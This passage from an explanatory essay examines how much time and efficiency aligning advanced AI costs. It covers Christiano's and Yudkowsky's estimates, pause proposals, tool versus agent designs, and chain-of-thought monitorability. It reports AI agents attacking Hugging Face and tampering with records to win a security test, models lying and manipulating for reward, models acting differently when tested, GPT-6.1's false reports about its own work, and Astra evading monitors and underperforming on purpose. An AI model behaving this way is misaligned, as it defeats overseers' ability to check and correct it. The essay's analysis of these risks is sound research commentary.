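Christiano answers that most of the disagreement comes earlier, over whether researchers can solve the problem on paper. If they can, and the solution needs no extra engineering, the organisation has no extra steps to get wrong. He thinks MIRI puts the chance of such a solution near zero. His answer does not weaken MIRI's objection if researchers fail to find one. Developers would then have to fix problems as they came up, and Christiano himself said that a ton of trial and error "seems pretty bad".

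Some of the technical optimists also think that the organisational problems are harder than the technical ones. Rohin Shah, who leads safety and alignment work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah argued that implementing safety work among the competing constraints of a frontier company is harder than working out what safety work to do.

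In the debate with Alfour, Christiano guessed that alignment would take 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. At the low end of that range, a developer that skipped this work could spend about 5% more on capabilities than a careful one with the same budget, and at the high end it could spend twice as much. He also expected concern about risk to delay AI by three to six months if the danger was significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad scenario. These are guesses about what worried developers would choose to do, not about how much alignment requires. Still, they show that he can hope for a competitive finished system while expecting a large development tax.

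Alfour guessed that investment would be only 1–5%. He was more worried that the money would achieve little, since funders have trouble telling good alignment work from bad.

### Others who expect to learn as they go

Several researchers have since made similar arguments about improving alignment one model at a time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He expects this because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress has been smooth. He also thinks pretraining on human text gives models a good understanding of human values. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme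 director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also says that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally as models improve. But he says developers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected. He still thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people.

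Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on progress staying smooth, but Christiano's recent forecasts suggest it may not. In 2021 he told Filan that AI would probably take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. By September 2026 he thought that an intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers build ever better AI researchers, could be much faster. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the six months after AI fully automates AI research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He was extremely uncertain about when that automation would happen. If progress is that fast, each generation of AI would have far less time to help align the next.

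### What would change Christiano's mind

In 2019, Christiano told AI Impacts that he was waiting for evidence on whether an AI would ever act nice to win people's trust and then betray them, despite modest efforts to prevent it. He also wanted to see whether AI systems would learn things that simple overseers didn't know and use that knowledge to get bad results past them. And he expected to learn from how much theoretical progress researchers made.

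The evidence on oversight is discouraging. Christiano thinks current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said the agents tampered with records and attacked the platform to get a good score on a cybersecurity test (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). They ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks an attempted AI takeover would follow almost the same course, except that these agents didn't see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

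The evidence on betrayal is weaker. In another of the lectures, which Gibbs (2026) covered for Newsweek in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. That undermines the breeding comparison, since the breeder can no longer trust how the animal behaves while being watched. But adjusting to a test is different from planning a later betrayal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been pursuing a score. The incidents Christiano describes fit his worry about oversight much better than his worry about false friendliness.

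He also seems less hopeful about theory than he was. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. This isn't directly comparable with his 2019 guess, which was about the chance that anyone would find a solution. He also said that RLHF, which he helped invent, "will probably break down at some point".

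The hand-over is still the plan, but Christiano sounds much less comfortable with it. According to the summary of Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) to help for the next few model generations. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. In 2019 he could picture AIs doing this over several generations. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as saying that his most obvious forecasting mistake was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated".

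His estimates of the danger have also risen, though they measure different things. In 2019 he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future 10% worse in expectation. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and in November he told Patel that the one-year risk was more like 10% than 1%. He thought the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He says these are subjective judgements that don't come from a precise model.

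Christiano's advice has changed accordingly. He wants developers to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level will take domestic and international coordination. In the terms he used in 2020, he is now asking developers to pay the alignment tax together, while his research group keeps trying to reduce it.

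## The view that alignment adds years

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that a careful developer would fall behind even if the theory of alignment turned out to be easy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Yudkowsky published the claim on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas, as a proposition for readers to vote on. He was writing for people who accepted that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis) but doubted that giving it the right goal would take much longer.

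### The 2017 proposition

The proposition compares two projects with the same ideas about how to build AGI and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and it ends with an aligned advanced AI. The other cuts every possible corner and ends with an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time, so ten people working side by side for a month use one month of it.

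Under the proposition, the careful project takes at least 50% longer than the corner-cutting one, or two years longer, whichever is less. The minimum delay is six months if the corner-cutting project takes one year, and two years if it takes four years or more. The minimum reaches a year only if cutting corners takes at least two years. If AI progress becomes so fast that the corner-cutting project needs only six months, the minimum delay is three months.

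These are minimums, and Yudkowsky set a low standard for success. A project could meet it and still have an almost three-in-four chance of failing, so reaching a 90% chance of success would probably take longer. The careful project may also stop at a more limited system than the other project, and matching the other's abilities could take longer still.

### Rockets, spacecraft software and surgery

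Yudkowsky's first support is a comparison with other engineering, which he calls the outside view. He lists six demands that a project might have to meet:

- safety of any kind
- working properly in a one-off situation that nobody can test in advance
- withstanding strong forces
- avoiding even a single catastrophic failure
- holding up when a powerful search process pushes the system into unusual states
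- matching complicated details of what the user wants

As far as he knows, any one of these usually adds at least 50% to development time. In a comment beside the text, he wrote that a project manager might call it extraordinary luck if a system with two or more of them didn't take at least 50% longer.

His examples include space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, and rockets, where he thinks most of the cost goes into preventing explosions. NASA produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, using multiple reviews and careful approval of every part. The OpenBSD project, which builds a secure operating system, kept its code smaller than that of the big Linux projects and probably spent far more than 50% extra time approving each element. He also guesses that making hospital equipment safe adds over 50% to its cost, even without the bureaucracy,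 and that surgeons need at least 50% longer to operate on people than they would on large plants if a 10% death rate were acceptable.

Most of these figures are Yudkowsky's guesses, and NASA's 100 is a ratio of costs. A manager who hires many reviewers to work at once can spend far more per line without taking nearly 100 times as long. His comparison of nuclear with coal plants is between two different technologies, so safety explains only part of the gap. He also picked the cases himself, from fields that are famous for expensive safety.

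The software examples also fit modern AI badly because its parameters can't be reviewed like code. NASA's reviewers could read every line before approving it, but nobody writes the billions of parameters in a neural network, so reviewers can't approve them one by one. Careful review still helps with the training code, but that code is a small part of what determines how the system behaves. The comparison may even be too optimistic, because NASA knew a method that produced reliable software if it spent enough money, and AI developers have no equivalent.

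The comparison to spacecraft fits some stages of AI development better than others. Developers can examine a trained model and return to an earlier version, which NASA couldn't do with a probe in flight. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe auditing a model during development with many methods in parallel, looking for warning signs such as tampering with its reward. If they find one, they try to identify the cause quickly, rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and train again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned, or until repeated failures of the same kind force them to change plans.

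Every pass through that loop still takes calendar time. If a corner-cutting developer needs six months to build a model and a careful one adds passes of one month each, three passes are enough to reach Yudkowsky's 50%. The loop also works only if the audits can catch the problem, which is harder when models adjust their behaviour during tests. The comparison with a space probe becomes reasonable again for a system capable enough to resist retraining, because its developers may not get another attempt after deploying it.

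Cryptography may be the best analogy for alignment. Yudkowsky contrasts an amateur who thinks his own encryption is secure with the community of experts that tries to make sure a channel is secure. Ordinary use doesn't expose a weak cipher, or a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is checking.

Yudkowsky also concluded from the history of AI that people tend to underestimate AI problems and should correct for it. In a well-known story, researchers assigned computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project, and it took the field decades. He expected general intelligence to one day solve many narrow problems without separate work on each, but he didn't expect it to solve alignment this way, because recognising what people value and acting on it are separate from understanding the physical world. Language models have weakened the first half of that argument, since they seem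 to learn a good deal about human values from text. Whether a model will act on what it has learned is still unsettled, and GPT-6.1's false reports about its own work suggest that it might not.

The only real timeline to compare with his 50% comes from GPT-3, a far weaker system, which OpenAI spent nine months aligning. Even if a careless rival could have skipped all nine months, the alignment work would have added 50% or more only if the rest of the project took 18 months or less. The rival would have needed much of that work anyway to make its model helpful.

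### The costs inside a careful project

Yudkowsky's second argument, the inside view, starts from the claim that people can build things they don't fully understand by making them much stronger than necessary. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, probably longer than they were required to. Engineers didn't know beforehand that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the Space Shuttle's boosters, would behave unexpectedly, so they couldn't have protected only those seals. He thinks a careful project without a deep understanding of AGI will have to protect everything.

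Some of the extra time on Arbital's list comes from having more to build. A careful project needs tools for inspecting and monitoring the AI, possibly including a separate AI trained on different data. It can't use large neural networks in parts of the system that must be transparent. It also has to do by hand some of the work that a careless project would leave to the AI's self-improvement, because a careful project allows self-improvement only in small parts that nobody needs to understand fully.

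The rest goes into working more slowly. The team reworks each new idea for making the AI more powerful until it meets the safety rules, and everyone studies the idea before approving it. The team also tests the whole system and its parts for longer, avoids commercial cloud servers, and keeps the AI off the internet. Human approval of major actions limits how fast the system can run. Before the AI acts, the programmers ask what it expects to happen and slow it down to examine its thinking. They also stop to investigate surprises that another team would only patch.

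Yudkowsky says his conclusion doesn't depend on this particular list, because anyone with a concrete plan for aligning AI will have some list of time-consuming precautions. He expects at least one important idea to take 500% more work than planned, which could be enough by itself for his conclusion to hold. If a component that would normally take a tenth of the project's time takes six times as long, it adds 50% to the whole project, provided the team can't work on other parts in the meantime.

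Nearly ten years later, only parts of the list still fit. The rule about avoiding large neural networks makes little sense for systems that consist almost entirely of one. The isolation he imagined is rare, because developers train models on text from the internet and sell them online. But companies do now stop when something surprises them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, and one item, limiting how far AI may improve its successors, has become company policy. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) gives the exact terms of his own commitment, which the philosopher and mathematician call tiny. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making later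 models more capable.

### Whether planning optimism helps his case

Yudkowsky suspects that people who expect a small delay are planning badly. He asks readers to imagine telling a software manager that a feature that affects every part of a project and must be very reliable will add only 10% to the project's time. He also recalls an experiment in which students' best-case and average-case forecasts were nearly the same, and the actual outcomes were usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts.

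But the careless project will run late too. Suppose a planner expects it to take 4 years and the careful one 4.8, or 20% longer. If both take 50% longer than planned, they finish after 6 and 7.2 years, and the careful one is still only 20% slower. The gap grows from about 10 months to 14, short of the two years the proposition requires. For the gap to reach two years, the 0.8 years of alignment work would have to take 2.5 times as long as planned while everything else took only 1.5 times as long.

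Alignment might be expected to overrun by more than the rest of the work, because it is the newest part and has to succeed under conditions that nobody can fully test. A careful team also won't shorten a delay by releasing the system with its faults, as a careless team could. So planning optimism is a good reason to raise an estimate of the delay, but it doesn't justify 50% in particular.

AI's help with research could widen the gap or narrow it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers credited much of the speed-up to AI. Much alignment work isn't well specified, so AI may speed it up less. If AI shortens the careless project from four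 years to two but shortens alignment work by less than half, alignment adds fewer months but a larger percentage to the schedule.

### How much time people now think alignment needs

The best-known recent figure comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote in September that developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and they used it to advance alignment. He didn't say that a year or two would be enough to solve alignment, or that less would be useless. He gave no calculation for his estimate of what extra time could achieve.

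He wants the time now because, he says, today's models are an almost endless source of insight. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* lists his four priorities for the time: better day-to-day operations (such as monitoring and secure test environments), alignment research, interpretability, and testing. If he is right, a year of delay is worth more close to dangerous capabilities than long before them. Yudkowsky's count of serial time leaves out this difference.

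The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, thinks a year or two is far too little time. Lifland (2026), one of its researchers, wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He and his colleagues don't think researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI speeding up safety research. Their estimate is compatible with Yudkowsky's because high confidence is a much stricter standard than his 25%.

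In the project's 2026 scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, the United States and China reach a verified agreement to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the writers as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They offer the scenario as their best guess at a good path rather than a forecast. Alignment accounts for only some of the decade, which also gives the world time to spread the technology's power widely and keep the changes reversible.

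*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* covers the case where a responsible company leads its rivals by only 1 to 12 months. It recommends that the company keep improving its AI until the AI can automate both AI research and safety work, then pause, spend most of its lead on safety, and hand the work over to AI. Pausing late makes each month more productive because more capable AI does more of the safety research, but the gain is limited because people must still understand the research well enough to know that it is correct. According to the roadmap, the plan doesn't ensure a high degree of safety, and a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome. If so, even twelve months used well would probably not be enough.

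### How much time they think developers can get

The delay that seems obtainable is much smaller. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted the possibilities by political will. Strong international cooperation could provide about ten years, and action by the US government alone could provide one to three. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead of two to nine months. In his Plan D, a small team inside a company gets a limited share of the company's compute and little support from anyone else.

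Amodei describes the competition similarly. In a passage from his November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a nine-month lead could add Yudkowsky's minimum delay without falling behind only if the careless project took 18 months or less, since half of 18 is nine. With a two-month lead, the careless project could take at most four months.

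Rules that slow every developer could provide more time than one company's lead. Amodei has proposed that the government make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated the effect with his project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

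| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Häggström multiplied the 14-day wait by six generations of models to get 84 days, assuming in Anthropic's favour that no progress would happen during the waits. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide the year or two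 he asked for.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't verify the dates. It also reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of its lead of several months. If so, four months was close to the longest that one company could wait without losing first place.

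Governments could bring about longer delays, but the first reactions weren't encouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". The US and China have since moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down for a decade.

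If a decade-long agreement collapsed, developers would have less time to align each new system than if they had never paused. Under Plan A, progress in AI software pauses from about 2030 while the world keeps adding computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts the increase at roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The extra computing power could help with safety research, but it would also make the intelligence explosion much faster if the agreement collapsed.

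## The view that safe superhuman AI must be a less efficient design

Yudkowsky's argument is about the extra time needed to build an aligned system. Other researchers expect a safe system to cost more to run or to do less even if its developer has years of extra time, because they think the features that make an AI efficient also make it hard to oversee. A less efficient design would lose its owner money or customers for as long as a rival offered the efficient one, whereas a delay ends once the careful developer catches up.

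The argument needs three premises:

1. Developers who search for capable designs without restricting the search will find the most efficient ones.
2. Those designs owe their efficiency to features that defeat oversight: reasoning that people can't read, long stretches of autonomous action, self-improvement, and no waiting for human approval.
3. No design without those features is equally efficient.

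### What an unrestricted search can find

The case for an unrestricted search is almost a matter of definition. Let D be all the designs that a developer could build, S the safe designs among them, and f(d) the performance that design d delivers per dollar. Then

best f(d) in S ≤ best f(d) in D,

because every safe design also belongs to D. The best safe design can tie with the best design overall but can't beat it.

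The best safe design can't be more efficient than the best design overall, but the gap is zero if the best design is safe, and otherwise it could be 1% or 99%. Developers also don't try every design. They choose an architecture and data, then train a few large models, so restricting them to safe designs can lead them to a better one than they would otherwise have found. In 2022, the alignment training that produced InstructGPT improved the model more cheaply than training a larger one would have.

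If developers use test scores as f, the search will favour any design that scores well, including one that games the tests. GPT-6.1 Astra beat its predecessors on difficult tasks, but OpenAI decided not to sell it.

Some alignment researchers think of the trade-off as a set of dials that run from "safer" to "more capable". A developer can give an agent more or less money, computing power and internet access, or make it more or less cautious about laws and social customs. Testing before release is another dial. Moderate testing improves the product because the team learns how it behaves, but beyond some point the same staff and compute would add more capability if used elsewhere.

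These researchers think such dials are unavoidable, so they would not reject a proposal just for having one. They would reject a proposal if its safe setting made some achievements impossible regardless of resources and also left the system too weak to help with alignment research. A limited system that can do that research might help people align its successor, which is all that Christiano's hand-over requires.

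### Why agents outcompete advisers

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, makes the best-known case that safe designs perform worse than less safe ones. He compares tool AIs, which compute answers for people to act on, with agent AIs, which act for themselves and learn from the results. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so he reasons that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

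Part of his argument is that customers want results more than advice. Drivers want to reach their destination more than they want good directions, and investors want profits more than stock tips. He expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents without removing the commercial pressure to adopt them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also attributes the labs' work on agents to customer demand.

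Branwen also claims, more surprisingly, that agents are better at thinking. A medical trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would. Experimenters who choose each measurement based on the last can do at least 50% better than those who divide their measurements evenly. He thinks an AI gains in the same way when it chooses which data to learn from, how long to think and when to consult a database.

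Most of those choices are harmless, though. An AI that selects its own training examples or tunes its own settings can still need permission to send an email. Autonomy comes in degrees, and trading firms already run highly autonomous programs that can take only a few kinds of action. It's also debatable how much of a model's intelligence comes from acting. Some researchers expect pretraining, which involves no acting, to keep supplying most of a model's ability, with agents as a thin layer on top. Reasoning models fit neither side perfectly, since they start from pretraining and then gain a great deal from reinforcement learning.

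Developer support for the competitive claim is most direct for self-improvement. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that his company steers its research towards AI that improves AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also doubted that greatly accelerating this research was the right choice for the field as a whole. If he is right about the frontier, a developer that keeps AI out of AI research will make every later model weaker than it would otherwise have been.

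### Waiting for a person

Human approval is the safeguard whose slowdown is easiest to calculate. Suppose a task takes an agent 100 steps, and one of them needs a person's approval, which takes as long as 1,000 steps. The task then takes as long as 1,100 steps, or 11 times as long as without approval. More generally, if a share p of the steps needs approval and each approval takes as long as k steps, the task takes 1 + pk times as long.

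Faster machines make the ratio worse. If the agent becomes ten times faster and the person doesn't, the agent finishes in a tenth of the time when working alone, but only about 8% sooner when supervised. The supervised task then takes 101 times as long as the unsupervised one. Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Branwen applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole system more than twice as fast.

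But these ratios measure delay, and the compute bill barely changes because the machine can work on other tasks while one waits. In the original example, 11 overlapping tasks would keep it fully busy, and ten people working continuously could handle the approvals. The developer would lose no output but would pay ten salaries. This works for thousands of unrelated customer requests, but it works badly when each experiment in a research project depends on the result of the last, as is partly the case in AI research.

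A developer could also ask for fewer approvals. One approval per 1,000 steps would only double the time. A harder problem is whether the approvals would still be useful. Branwen describes how human involvement changed in "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. An approver who understands less than the system does could likewise add delay and errors without adding much safety.

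### Designs that do less on purpose

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the tool AI that Branwen argues against. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool would calculate the best action, as an agent would, but explain it to the user instead of carrying it out. Karnofsky expected a tool with general intelligence to be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. A tool is slower, since a person must carry out every plan, and some of its safety depends on that person reading the plan carefully. The explanation might leave out a serious drawback, and users who have come to trust a tool check it less.

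The split between calculating and acting also makes the restriction easy to remove, because anyone with a good enough tool could connect its output to a program that carries out the plans. *Tools want to become agents* gives another reason to expect people to remove it. A tool that looks for the best plan has to consider all of its owner's resources, and the most powerful of them may be the AI itself, so the best plan could be to let the AI act.

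An oracle AI answers questions from inside a closed computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Branwen summarises the case. Oracles work best on problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find, such as the factors of a large number. When checking takes more work, people could verify a random sample of answers. An oracle loses most of its value on questions where checking is about as hard as solving, which may include judging a business strategy. Even a safe oracle could give dangerous answers to a malicious owner.

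In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more ambitious non-agentic design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and would try to explain the world rather than act in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty so that the system wouldn't state one theory with false confidence.

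A Scientist AI wouldn't write and deploy software or run a company, so it would give up the market for finished work. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it to help human scientists and as a guardrail that checks the actions of other companies' agents. A guardrail would run alongside the agent and so add compute. If it used as much compute to judge each action as the agent used to choose it, the total would double. It would also have to predict well enough to work out what a superhuman agent is planning, and learn to predict agents without becoming one. That may be hard, since GPT-3 learned to imitate agents convincingly from text prediction alone.

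Single-task systems give up generality. One of Branwen's examples is a classifier that predicts which chemical compounds would make useful drugs and leaves the trials to doctors. Such a system can be far better than people at its job, and its narrowness limits the damage it could do by itself. But each new job needs a new system, and nobody knows how to divide alignment research into such narrow jobs. Two other limited designs are microscope AI, in which people study what a trained model has learned instead of running it, and STEM AI, which learns only science and engineering.

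### Readable reasoning

The best current test of this view is human-readable reasoning, because developers now have to decide how much efficiency to give up for it. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. An ordinary transformer runs each piece of text through its layers once, and it can carry a result from the last layers back to the first only by writing it down. Long reasoning therefore has to appear in the text, where a monitor, usually another AI, can look for plans to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations called this a unique opportunity for safety, though they acknowledged that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

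A looped transformer weakens that guarantee. It runs its internal state through the same block of layers several times before writing each word, so it can do more reasoning per word, but nobody can read the extra steps. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news site The Information reported that part of the model worked this way. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning.

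Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning its longest chain of steps, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, called looping a "tiny architectural tweak" that does not necessarily hide a model's reasoning. Greenblatt was less reassured, pointing out that Pachocki's statement would also be true if the number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low but could easily raise it.

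How strongly competition would push on that dial depends on what looping saves. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but other research gives good reason to doubt that this holds in general. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared models that did the same number of layer computations for each word, with up to eight passes through a shared block. Running one block eight times takes as much calculation as running eight different blocks once. Looping cut the number of parameters by a factor of up to 3.2, which reduces memory use but not computation.

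Looping can even waste compute. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) proposes a training recipe to overcome what it describes as its main obstacle, that adding parameters can beat adding loops for a fixed training budget. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that loops pay off when a model learns them from the start with a large budget. Loops added after pretraining do worse than ordinary models with the same running compute, unless the model can vary the number of loops. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* put the speed gain from the Loopies recipe at about 30%, from better use of memory. If that is typical, a developer who refuses to loop gives up some efficiency, but far less than 90%.

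It is less clear how much depth a developer can add before monitoring suffers. The same LessWrong post cites experiments in which models with 1.3 times as many layers could complete tasks twice as long without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would make those tasks about six times as long. But the experiments had several confounders, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute thinks a limit on depth would have to be very low to matter much.

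### What Astra lost

Astra's larger loss of readability seems to have little to do with loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage the testers had requested. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's technical documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

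OpenAI also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra could have behaved better, but if the flags came partly from reading the chain of thought, it could also have received fewer because it writes down less of its reasoning. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests that instructed it to try, so it shows more about Astra's ability to evade them than its tendency to do so.

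Pachocki blamed three trends for the decline. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and developers have to supervise some of those messages, which gives models an incentive to hide things. Models are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter without any written reasoning. The last trend most strongly supports the efficient-design argument, because general progress in pretraining moves reasoning out of the written text even when nobody sets out to hide it. A developer could avoid loops with a modest loss, but refusing better pretraining would mean giving up one of the main sources of new ability.

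OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tried to measure how much efficiency developers lose by choosing more readable models. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about a hundred, gave each one the same kind of reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding, and compared how readable the models were at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more compute to run. A developer that spent that extra compute on the large model instead would get slightly more capability and much less readability. OpenAI called the difference a "monitorability tax".

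The tax was small only when the large model was using little reasoning effort, because only then could the smaller model replace it. On the hardest problems, where the large model also reasons at length, there may be no smaller model that can match it, and the developer would have to accept less ability. OpenAI also trained each model only once and did not count the extra waiting time, which some customers would notice.

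Readability doesn't always trade off against ability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked small models through reinforcement learning and found a weak and inconsistent relationship between the two. Training one 1.5-billion-parameter model only on following instructions made its reasoning very readable but substantially reduced its performance. In other cases, readability and ability rose together. The December study by OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did little harm to readability. Astra's decline nine months later is a reason not to extrapolate from such results.

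Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI checks all customer use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". Some checks are cheaper because developers need them only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI found that hidden behaviour was easier to detect when it asked a model follow-up questions about a finished answer and read the model's reasoning as it replied.

A limit on unreadable reasoning would put each company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals accepted the same limit. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that such a standard could use, the longest chain of reasoning that a model can do without putting it into words. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much hidden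 reasoning their designs allow, which would let outsiders see whether a company had increased it. Pachocki expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. If so, a careful developer with readable models could sometimes move faster than one that can't tell what its models are doing, though it would have no advantage over a rival that doesn't care what its models are doing.

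### Saving costly designs for dangerous tasks

Even if safe designs are much less efficient, developers may not need them for everything. Ozzie Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that the usual objection to expensive safety assumes developers apply it to every action. He proposes reserving expensive, highly reliable agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much and the rest cost the same, the average cost rises by about 10%.

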